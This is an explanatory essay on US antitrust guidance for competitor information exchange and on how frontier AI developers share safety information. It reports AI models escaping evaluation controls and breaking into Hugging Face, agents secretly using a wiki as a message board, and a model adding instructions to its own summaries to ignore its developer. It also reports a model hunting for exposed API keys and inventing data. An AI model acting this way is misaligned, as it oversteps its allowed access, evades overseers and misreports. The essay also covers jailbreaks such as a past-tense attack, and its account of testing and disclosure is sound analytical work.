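In December 2014 the FTC published a blog post, *Information exchange: be reasonable*, that repeated the survey conditions without limiting them to health care. It advised companies that the agencies would generally not challenge a "data exchange" that met the conditions. Read literally, its test for exchanges outside the zone was slightly stricter than the 1996 test. An exchange now had to promote competition, whereas in 1996 it was enough that the harm did not outweigh the benefits.

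The post also gave two examples that show why the type of information matters. The FTC had recently accused the chief executives of two hair transplant companies of telling each other about future products, price floors, discounts and expansion plans. FTC staff did not object, however, when a group of money transmitters proposed a database of agents they had dropped for breaking the law or company policy. The database would identify individual agents rather than report anonymous averages, but the staff thought it was unlikely to help the companies coordinate prices and could help them comply with money-laundering laws. The FTC added that highly technical information was less likely to cause concern, and cited a 2014 statement on cybersecurity.

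Two years later the Department of Justice and FTC gave similar advice to employers in every industry. Their *Antitrust Guidance for Human Resource Professionals* (2016) explains that an exchange of pay information may be lawful if a neutral third party manages it, the information is relatively old, and the results combine enough sources to conceal each one. It gives no numbers and refers readers to the health care survey statement for detail. It also distinguishes sharing pay information, which could lead to a civil suit, from agreeing on pay, which the DOJ now intended to prosecute as a crime.

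Trade associations and data firms in other industries also built the survey conditions into their own rules. The conditions were convenient for lawyers, who could check the age of the data and count the contributors without defining a market or estimating an effect on prices. They also gave competitors a reason to hire an outside firm to collect their figures. The oil companies in *Todd* had done that too, but their salary surveys would have failed the conditions on data age and number of contributors.

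The safety zone's numbers stayed the same while data processing improved enormously. Citing litigation over poultry and pork, Competition Policy International (2020) described information exchange as a growing source of potential harm to competition. It argued that the law should focus on the merits of the exchange instead of looking for an additional anticompetitive agreement. Better computing also made averaging a less certain protection, because a company with enough overlapping reports could automate the kind of subtraction that exposed the sixth hospital's $45 wage.

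## 2023 and 2024: the agencies withdraw their guidance

On February 2, 2023, Doha Mekki, the second-ranking official in the DOJ's Antitrust Division, told a conference in Miami that the department would withdraw its three policy statements on health care. The safety zone for surveys was then almost thirty years old. Her speech, which the department published as *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division Delivers* (2023), explains the decision much more fully than the official announcements do.

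The next day, the Justice Department withdrew the original 1993 statements, the 1996 revision and the 2011 statement on accountable care organizations, calling them "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing".

The FTC followed on July 14, when its three commissioners voted unanimously to withdraw the 1996 and 2011 statements, according to the FTC. The other two seats were vacant. The commission did not list the 1993 statements, but the agencies had replaced those in 1994, so the practical effect was the same as that of the DOJ's withdrawal. For the five months between the two withdrawals, a hospital wage survey could be inside the FTC's safe harbor while the DOJ no longer had one.

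Neither agency offered a replacement. Mekki said the DOJ had no immediate plans for one. The FTC said it would apply general antitrust principles and judge conduct case by case.

### Mekki's case against the conditions

Mekki said that the agencies had written the safety zones when companies shared information "in manila envelopes and through fax machines". Computers had since become much better at extracting value from data, which she argued had weakened most of the conditions.

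Mekki began with the use of a third party to manage the survey. She said that an exchange through an intermediary can have the same effects as a direct one, and that the intermediary sometimes makes them worse. She did not explain how, but the Justice Department did three years later, in the *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for its case against the data company Agri Stats. Competitors are more likely to act on figures they trust, and a third party that audits the data gives them a reason to trust it. A sales manager who phones a rival may be lied to about its prices, but a consultant with access to the rival's accounts can report the true ones.

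The next condition was that the data be more than three months old. Mekki said that pricing algorithms and machine learning can make historical data more useful to competitors. Several years of old prices may show how a company behaves, even if a single old price reveals little about today's. For example, a program might find that a manufacturer cuts its price by about 5% whenever it has more than two months' stock. A competitor could use that pattern to predict a price cut the next time stock builds up, even though every price in the data is out of date.

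Old data can also be useful without any software. The Justice Department pointed out in 2026 that information several months old may still describe the current market if contracts are renewed only once or twice a year. In the earlier example of five hospitals, a consultant published January's wages in May. If the hospitals changed their pay only in January, each would have learned from the survey what its competitors were still paying in May.

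Mekki made a similar argument about averages. In *Todd*, the Second Circuit had already found that the oil companies could separate survey results that seemed to be combined. Software makes this separation faster, so the difference between combined and individual figures "may be eroded", in Mekki's words. But the safety zone never covered a survey from which recipients could identify one provider's prices, so if software could separate an average into individual prices, the survey was already outside the zone. Her argument is therefore evidence that the condition had become hard to check, not that it permitted too much.

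Finally, Mekki said that having five or more participants did not guarantee that an exchange was harmless, especially if together they held a large share of the market. The conditions left this gap because they capped one provider's share of each statistic but not the participants' combined market share. She cited the 365 lumber companies of 1921, the 18 box makers in *Container*, the 14 oil companies in *Todd*, and suits the DOJ brought in 2018 over exchanges among more than twelve groups of television stations. She also quoted Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the *Todd* opinion before joining the Supreme Court. Sotomayor thought that a larger group might need an organized data exchange more than a very small one, whose members can coordinate without it.

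These cases are good evidence that exchanges among many firms can harm competition, but they don't do much to show that the safety zone was too generous, because the lumber, box and salary exchanges all involved information too recent or too detailed to meet its conditions. Mekki's example of collusion by algorithm was a criminal case against an online seller of wall posters who pleaded guilty to fixing prices, which no safe harbor has ever protected. She said that troubling conduct could satisfy "many if not all" of the conditions, but she described no exchange that had satisfied all of them.

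The technological argument does not depend on such an example, since an agency can reasonably change a rule before anyone exploits it. But the argument supports revising the conditions of the safe harbors at least as well as it supports withdrawing the safe harbors. The agencies could have required older data or more contributors.

### The poultry wage case

Mekki's main recent example was a civil suit the DOJ filed in July 2022 against poultry processors. The department alleged that they had exchanged information about wages and benefits for years, with the help of a data consulting firm. At least 15 processors had taken part at some point. The department's theory was that the exchange itself reduced competition for workers, so it did not have to prove an agreement on what to pay them.

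Three processors, the consulting firm and the firm's president agreed to settle when the DOJ sued. The terms included barring the firm and its president from the industry. The DOJ had treated a third party as a safeguard in its old guidance, but here it treated one as a participant in the violation. There were also three times as many processors as the safety zone required.

A fourth processor, George's, settled later, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2023). In the same month, May 2023, the department answered public objections in its *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2023), a step the law requires before a court can enter such a settlement as a judgment. Because the case settled, the court did not rule on whether a wage exchange of this kind is illegal.

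The FTC gave wage surveys as a reason for its own withdrawal. In *Federal Trade Commission Withdraws Healthcare Enforcement Policy Statements*, the commission objected that companies had used the safety zone in industries "never contemplated by the agencies", including to share wage and benefit information with other employers. For support, it cited a part of Mekki's speech that does not mention wages, although she had described the poultry case earlier in the speech.

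The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the FTC's 2014 blog post and the agencies' 2016 guidance on pay, which both pointed companies outside health care to the survey conditions. An employer outside health care that relied on the safety zone was doing roughly what the agencies had suggested. An employer that ignored some of the conditions had misused the guidance, but neither Mekki nor the FTC said which companies had done this or which conditions they had ignored.

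### Agri Stats

On September 28, 2023, less than three months after the FTC's withdrawal, the DOJ sued Agri Stats. The company collected data from the largest processors of chicken, pork and turkey and sold them reports comparing their performance. Six states joined the suit. According to the advocacy group Economic Liberties, the participating processors sold more than 90% of the country's broiler chicken (chicken raised for meat), 80% of its pork and 90% of its turkey.

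Agri Stats took figures directly from the processors' accounting systems, audited them, and sorted the products into narrow categories by cut, weight and packaging. It told each processor how its price for a product compared with the national average and where that price ranked among the companies selling the product. A processor that learned its price was fifth highest of six knew it could probably charge more, since most of its customers' other suppliers already did. Account managers also suggested products and customers to consider for a price increase.

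Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocery stores and restaurants, which might have used them to find out where they were overpaying. It also refused to sell to farmers and workers. The Justice Department treated this one-sidedness as a harm in its own right, because the better informed side has the advantage in a negotiation.

The department's economic expert, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that the reports showed to be low as to cut one that they showed to be high. In a competitive market, high prices should fall about as often as low prices rise. After allowing for other influences, he also estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when the reporting stopped. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% after Agri Stats began a bacon program, and fell by about 8.6% after it ended.

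This is much stronger evidence of harm than the courts had in the lumber or cardboard cases, but the private antitrust suits that led Agri Stats to stop its pork and turkey reports may also have made processors more cautious about raising prices. A trial might have separated the effect of the suits from the effect of stopping the reports. The company's president, Eric Scholer, said its reports had helped chicken producers expand production and reduce costs, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026).

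The department's theory extended beyond prices. It accepted that shared data can help inefficient companies copy better methods, but warned that fast copying reduces the reward for inventing them. That concern could also apply to an exchange of technical information.

In April 2026 the court refused to decide the case for Agri Stats without a trial. The trial was to begin on May 18, but on May 7 the parties filed a proposed settlement. Its terms make an interesting comparison with the withdrawn safety zone:

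| | Safety zone, 1996 | Agri Stats before the settlement | Proposed settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | More than 3 months | 6 to 13 days in weekly reports, 30 to 60 days in monthly ones | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days after a production decision |
| Contributors to a statistic | At least 5 | Sometimes 2 | At least 3, for statistics covering half or more of a meat's sales |
| Largest contributor | 25% of the statistic | At least 50% where only 2 contributed | 70% of the statistic, with the same limitation |
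| Prices | Allowed | Reported product by product | No sales reports or non-public prices |
| Access for buyers | Not required | Refused | Required for most reports |

The conduct the department challenged was well outside the safety zone, so the zone would not have protected Agri Stats even if the agencies had kept it. The settlement is looser than the old conditions about the age of the data and the number of contributors, but stricter about prices and about openness, which the agencies had not required in the 1990s. A subsidiary of Agri Stats may keep publishing price reports because they are less detailed and anyone can buy them. When it adds a product category, at least five processors must contribute and none may account for more than half of the sales.

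Critics thought the settlement too weak. Lee Hepner of Economic Liberties said in Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* that it gave processors an incentive to get around the ban by publishing more data. The Justice Department presented wider access to the data as a benefit, because buyers could use it too. Both could be right, since publication helps buyers bargain and also lets competitors watch one another.

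The settlement would last ten years, with a monitor for up to seven. The public had 60 days from June 5, 2026 to comment, according to the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), and the court may then enter the settlement if doing so is in the public interest. A May 18 order requires Agri Stats to follow the terms until the court enters the judgment or finally refuses to. In a separate case, a judge approved a settlement between Agri Stats and chicken consumers on September 1, as Vickers (2026) reported in *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes*. The consumers received no money, but the company agreed to change its conduct.

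### RealPage

The DOJ's suit against RealPage, filed with eight states in August 2024, came closest to the problem Mekki had described. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the complaint, competing landlords gave the company non-public data about their rents and leases, and the software based its recommendations to each landlord on the pooled data.

A landlord using such software does not need to see a competitor's figures. Hiding raw data from competitors, as the survey conditions required, offers little protection if a program uses all of that data to recommend a price to each of them. For the same reason, it hardly matters whether anyone could work out one landlord's rents from an average.

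In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement with RealPage, subject to court approval. The company could train its models on non-public lease data only if the data were at least twelve months old, and its software could not use competitors' non-public data to recommend rents. The twelve-month minimum is four times that of the old safety zone and about eight times the 45-day average that the department later accepted from Agri Stats. An agency deciding case by case could be expected to set different limits, because a model can learn from data that would be of little use to a sales manager. But a lawyer in another industry could not tell from the two settlements how old a client's data should be.

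The department kept this policy after the administration changed in January 2025. That September, Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, said that not all pricing algorithms were bad but promised to crack down on shared algorithms that rely on competitively sensitive data (Vasant, 2025, *US DOJ's Slater signals tougher enforcement as algorithms spread*).

### The 2000 guidelines

The health care withdrawals left the general guidelines of 2000 in place, including their safety zones for collaborations with a small market share and for joint research. On December 11, 2024, the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines too, in *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*. This mattered more to technology companies than the earlier withdrawals did, because the 2000 guidelines applied to every industry and covered research directly.

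The agencies gave several reasons. The courts had decided important cases on collaboration since 2000. The guidelines relied on policy statements that were no longer in effect, including the health care statements. The guidelines also used outdated methods of analysis and did not address artificial intelligence or pricing algorithms. The agencies added that the guidelines risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes".

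This last reason is much broader than Mekki's, which was that particular conditions had become outdated. No federal antitrust statute contains a safe harbor for wage surveys or for firms with 20% of a market, and none did in 1993. If the lack of a statutory basis is a reason to withdraw a safe harbor, it is equally a reason not to adopt a new one with better numbers. But an agency does not need a special statute to announce how it plans to use its discretion.

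The agencies expressly kept their 2014 statement on cybersecurity and repeated that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns", because such information is valuable and very technical. They were evidently still willing to reassure competitors about sharing one type of information while withdrawing general guidance about the rest.

The FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 3 to 2 for the withdrawal. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two Republicans who dissented, objected to the timing. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he argued that the outgoing commission should neither withdraw nor issue guidance when a newly elected president would take office in 40 days. He did not defend the contents of the guidelines, and he agreed that the commission should revisit its guidance periodically. His dissent therefore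 left him free to write new guidance instead of restoring the old when he became chairman the following month. In 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines.

The other dissenter, Melissa Holyoak, also complained about the timing, but her main objection was that the agencies had not replaced the guidelines. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she wrote that this "leaves businesses grasping in the dark".

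Alvaro Bedoya, who voted for the withdrawal, answered both of them in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024). He replied to the point about the election, "We are not on vacation." He thought the commission was failing in its duty as long as it left flawed guidance in place, because businesses might rely on it by mistake. He added that businesses were not left without information, since the agencies had named the relevant court decisions and encouraged companies to read the law for themselves. He also looked forward to new guidance from the next administration.

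Holyoak reasonably objected that the suggestion to read the law assumes every business has antitrust lawyers "on speed dial" and would make all guidance unnecessary, including the merger guidelines that the same commission had issued a year earlier. The five decisions that the agencies cited were also little help with information exchange. They deal mainly with college athletes' compensation, the licensing of football team logos, a joint venture's gasoline prices, a ban on hiring between McDonald's franchises, and an alliance of two airlines. A company that wanted to share information with a competitor would have learned more from *Gypsum* and *Todd*.

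Bedoya's argument about the danger of outdated guidance was stronger. A company that followed the 2000 guidelines could still lose a private suit under later case law, and might have been better off without the false reassurance. However, the Justice Department and FTC conceded that parts of the guidelines might still state the law accurately, but did not say which parts.

### What the critics said

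Most of the published criticism came from law firms that advise companies on these rules. Davis Polk's *DOJ withdraws three outdated healthcare antitrust policies* said that many industries besides health care had relied on the safe harbors for about three decades, and warned that conduct once considered safe now carried unforeseen risks. Steptoe's *The DOJ Withdraws Three Outdated Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* expected consequences in every industry for benchmarking, in which companies compare their costs or performance with those of others.

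Critics also objected to how the agencies withdrew the guidance. Mekki's speech gave companies one day's notice of the DOJ's withdrawal. American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* complained that the FTC's delay in following the DOJ added to the confusion. Hogan Lovells' *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies* said that when the FTC did act, it failed to explain what was outdated about the statements. The FTC's statement does cite Mekki's speech, so readers could look up the reasoning, but the speech is mostly about information exchange and says almost nothing about why the safety zones for hospital mergers or joint purchasing were withdrawn.

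There was also a more specific worry about criminal liability. JD Supra's *FTC Joins DOJ in Withdrawing from Long-Standing Health Care Antitrust Policy* pointed out that the DOJ had promised to apply the rule of reason to some conduct it might otherwise have considered illegal per se, and that it prosecutes per se violations as crimes. Losing that promise was serious for doctors who set joint prices through a network. It matters less for exchanges of information alone, because the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to them in *Gypsum* and the agencies cannot change that.

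The critics' most important claim is that companies will give up harmless exchanges because they can no longer be sure how the agencies will react. This is plausible, particularly for small firms and for exchanges that benefit each participant only modestly. A trade association, for example, might decide that a survey is not worth the cost of a legal opinion. The size of the effect is hard to measure, though, because there is no record of the surveys that were never conducted.

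The agencies replied that the guidance had never been binding and that companies could look to recent enforcement actions instead. The safety zone had described exchanges the agencies would leave alone, and enforcement is a poor substitute for that part of the guidance. Companies can learn from a suit such as Agri Stats what the government considers clearly harmful, but the agencies rarely publish anything about exchanges they review and decide not to challenge.

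Some practitioners expected the 2024 withdrawal to have little effect. Steptoe's *Agencies' Withdrawn Collaboration Guidelines Don't Change Much* took this view, though it also criticized the agencies for their reluctance to give guidance. Mayer Brown (2026) still listed the old safety-zone numbers in training slides for an antitrust symposium, but gave the 25% cap as a share of the relevant market. In the actual safety zone, the cap was a share of each statistic, which is easier to calculate.

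### The legal effect

Congress did not amend the Sherman Act in 2023 or 2024, and the withdrawals did not overrule any decision, so private plaintiffs could bring the same suits as before.

Suppose a hospital association had planned a wage survey that met every condition of the safety zone. On February 2, 2023, the association's lawyer could have checked five conditions and advised that neither agency was likely to sue. By February 4, the law had not changed, but the lawyer would have had to study the local market for nurses, consider how the hospitals might use the data, and guess how the DOJ would view both.

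## 2023 to 2026: what rival AI developers share about safety

In July 2023, the same month the FTC withdrew its health care statements, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry group. Its mandate was to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Most of the known safety exchanges between frontier developers now go through the forum. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models directly, and OpenAI publicly reports some of its own incidents.

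### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, according to the group. Much of its work is public. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a series of technical reports on managing the most severe risks, and more than $10 million in research funding that the group allocated with a partner.

The confidential part began in March 2025, when all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. By then the agencies had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines as well, so the companies had no general safe harbor to design the agreement around. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that it had spent the past year with the members' technical experts and lawyers, working out the scope and the legal protections. The agreement covers three categories of information:

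- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards or make it malfunction. Examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attack and how it works.
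- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack.

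The forum says that the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. That is plausible, since a list of working jailbreaks is immediately useful to anyone trying to block them. But outsiders can't check the claim, because neither the February update nor a longer paper in May gives the number of reports exchanged or an example of a safeguard that a company changed because of one.

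The May paper, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), lists nine ways recipients may use the information, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. It repeatedly adds that the purpose must be safety or security. The forum also says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance, but it does not describe the arrangements.

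The forum restricts what subjects companies can share information about and how they can use it, whereas the old safety zone for surveys relied on delaying and averaging data. A three-month delay would defeat the purpose of sharing a jailbreak, which matters most while it still works, and an average of six companies' vulnerabilities would be useless.

Capabilities of concern are the category most likely to include competitively sensitive information. Suppose a developer warns the others that a model it is still training is far better than its last one at finding software flaws. The warning may help them prepare for a new kind of attack, but it also suggests that the developer's next product will be very good at programming. Even if a rule allows recipients to use the warning only for safety, they will still know about it when they plan their own releases. The forum says it brings together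 the teams that work directly on the risks, which would help if those teams don't share what they learn with the people who decide on products and prices.

As of May 2026, only the six members took part. The forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments. The lumber companies of 1921 were more open with the government, sending their reports to the Department of Justice and the FTC from the start. The forum has a better reason for secrecy, because criminals could use a leaked jailbreak. But companies such as xAI and Mistral are not members, and their models may have the same weaknesses.

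### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Neither company had to give the other much. OpenAI ran all its tests of the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, the interface paying customers use to connect their software to a model. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests. Because the exercise covered only released models, it revealed little about either company's next product. Both companies probably conceded more by letting a competitor publish a list of their models' failures.

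OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

| Area | What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Whether a user could make a model break its operator's rules or reveal a secret | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores on protecting a password |
| Jailbreaks | 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
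| Hallucination | Whether a model invented facts when it could not look them up | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more things up |
| Scheming | Whether a model would deceive people or pursue hidden aims | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall |

The jailbreak tests show what developers can learn from each other. One simple attack put a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. This was the most effective attack on the two Claude models, and it worked even more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The two companies had trained their models separately but ended up with the same weakness, which OpenAI's o3 largely avoided.

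The scores are less reliable. OpenAI's researchers read through the apparent failures on the jailbreak test and concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models came from mistakes by the automatic grader. It often marked a polite redirection as a failure, and the Claude models redirected users more often. Another test was biased against OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI had built it from conversations in which people had misled them. OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions.

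Anthropic, in turn, examined whether OpenAI's models would cooperate with misuse or flatter users, among other things. OpenAI said that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. Its engineers therefore seem to have confirmed known concerns more than they discovered new ones, though some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, were more unusual.

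This was an early trial, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the later release of Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Researchers from an Anthropic fellowship program and another developer, Thinking Machines Lab, then compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to Anthropic, they generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced the models to choose between competing principles.

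A company can pay for access to a rival's released model and run tests like these without any agreement. But unlike the participants in the 2025 arrangement, an ordinary customer cannot have the outside safeguards relaxed and has nobody at the other company to help explain an odd result.

### Sharing to stop model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The US companies were concerned that Chinese competitors were violating their terms of service by harvesting answers from their models. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

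Someone who needs a million answers could spread the questions over hundreds of accounts at three companies, so that no account looks unusual to any of them. If the companies pool descriptions of suspicious accounts, they have a better chance of noticing that the same operator is running the accounts.

The exchange about copying is harder to call a safety exchange than the others. Copying can create a safety problem, because the copy need not keep the original's safeguards. But it also creates a cheaper competitor, so the companies would have a commercial reason to stop it even if every copy were safe. A report on copying is also of little use unless it helps the other companies recognize a particular customer, whereas a jailbreak works regardless of who types it in.

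### The work OpenAI confirmed in September 2026

According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, Chris Lehane confirmed on September 15 that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google. He compared the work to safety cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. At least part of the work concerned a new standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted an organization, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before their release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

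The talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown in AI development on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By September 24 the companies had tentatively named the planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

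Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce those standards.

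Such a body could handle more sensitive information than the 2025 trial did, because tests before release reveal what a company is about to sell. Much would depend on whether members saw one another's results or only the body's staff did. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he wanted guardrails too, and that the dispute was about who would write them and who could take part.

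### Publishing incidents instead

A developer can also warn its rivals by publishing safety information. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls of an evaluation and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 26, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

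OpenAI was slower to disclose an earlier case. On September 7, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over the site and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI had not disclosed this. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that it had considered the episode similar to others it had already shared, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behavior. The forum's updates describe types of information, not individual reports, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's rivals had heard about the wiki before Nolan's report.

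Nine days after Nolan's report, OpenAI published six more cases and a procedure for future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe them in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. In one, an unreleased model that keeps summaries of its own work added instructions to them to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public code on GitHub for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for paid services, and invented earnings data when it could not get the real figures. Models in supposedly separate training runs also used an internal software repository to exchange questions and answers.

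Engineers at any other company, or at a university, could act on these descriptions, for instance by checking whether a model's summaries contain instructions to itself. This includes engineers outside the forum, such as those at Mistral. But the earliest case was already about eleven months old, dating from the previous October. Under the new procedure, OpenAI intends to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, will take longer.

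The table compares publication with the two private arrangements that the participants have described in the most detail:

| | Forum agreement | 2025 mutual evaluation | OpenAI's incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six member companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they share | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Results of safety tests | Descriptions of misbehavior by its models |
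| Who runs it | The forum | The two companies | OpenAI's own staff |
| Who else sees it | No outsiders as of May 2026 | The public | The public |
| Main limit | Recipients may use it only for safety and security | Released models only | Security and legal duties can delay details |

Some information is too dangerous to publish. Suppose Google discovers a jailbreak that works on both its own model and Anthropic's. Google can block it in a week, but Anthropic would need a month. If Google publishes the method as soon as its own model is safe, criminals can use it against Anthropic's for up to three weeks. If Google waits until Anthropic is ready, Anthropic has to learn about the jailbreak another way, most obviously through a private message. Test data about biological weapons is also too dangerous to publish, as are the names of suspected attackers, who would change their methods if they saw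 their names published. The forum wants to share some of its tools privately for this reason.

Public reports also tend to lack the detail investigators need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of an incident into those in the system itself (such as its training data), those in its surroundings (such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page) and mistakes in the model's reasoning. To tell these apart, an investigator may need the agent's activity logs, access to the system, and information about the tools it used. The paper proposes that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request. A short public description of the model that searched for API keys cannot establish why it did so, and the logs that might explain it could contain trade secrets or customers' data.

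Companies can share such cases through an independent evaluator instead of giving them directly to a competitor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found 24 incidents in public documents for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of them in Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 in an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how badly its models behave. Companies taking part in an assessment in early 2026 supplied two more incidents anonymously. METR complained that the public accounts often contained very little information, which made the incidents harder to grade.

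Even so, private exchange is a poor substitute for publication, because customers, regulators and smaller developers learn nothing from it. The published cases are also a tiny part of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial, but only people with access to them can judge.

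The Frontier Model Forum favors voluntary sharing for near misses and minor incidents, and formal reports to the government for serious ones. It warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, or if they are unsure what the law allows. It therefore argues that joining an exchange should not trigger a duty to report to regulators. Companies do have this incentive to share less, but the forum's members are also the companies that would have to report. A government could require reports of serious incidents whether or not a company had told its rivals, so that joining an exchange would create no extra duty.

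### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the work of a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, one of which was information sharing:

| Company | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C |
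| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | D- | F |

Each of the top three companies got its highest grade for information sharing, though it was only one step above its next-best grade. Meta belongs to the forum, but its grade was much closer to xAI's than to those of the other three members in the table.

The grades measure openness toward the public and governments, and none of the ten indicators covers what a company tells its competitors. Two concern whether it publishes the instructions that govern its models' behavior. Five concern voluntary commitments, including whether it answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Only one deals directly with reporting serious incidents. A company could do well by publishing documents and signing pledges without telling its rivals about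 a dangerous flaw, and it could still get a D if it shared every flaw through the forum.

The panel also used no evidence from after June 3, 2026, so OpenAI's B- does not reflect the Hugging Face attack, the delay in disclosing the wiki incident, or the reporting procedure that followed.

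## How the law applies to each kind of AI safety exchange

Two law papers cover this question most fully. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI developers under Article 101 of the EU treaty, the European counterpart of Section 1. They expected that anything that raised legal problems in Europe would probably raise them in the United States too, and thought that developers could avoid most of these problems through careful design. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applied US law and concluded that joint testing and incident sharing would probably survive the rule of reason, but that an agreement to hold back models might be illegal per se.

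### Five kinds of exchange

The legal risk depends largely on how much a developer learns about what its competitors will do next. The five kinds of exchange below are listed approximately from least to most risky. The order isn't exact because a detailed incident report about an unreleased model can reveal more than a test of a released one.

A developer that publishes safety research on its own has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. Competitors can infer which problems its researchers are working on, but so can customers and universities. Two companies that write a paper together have an agreement, which a court would judge under the rule of reason. The risk is small as long as each company decides independently what else to publish and when, but it is much greater if competitors agree not to publish. Hua and Belfield warned that a binding industry rule against releasing dangerous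 research could count as a limit on output, and that large companies might shape the rule to hold back newcomers. Both writers suggested instead leaving out only the most dangerous passages, or showing the work to a restricted group.

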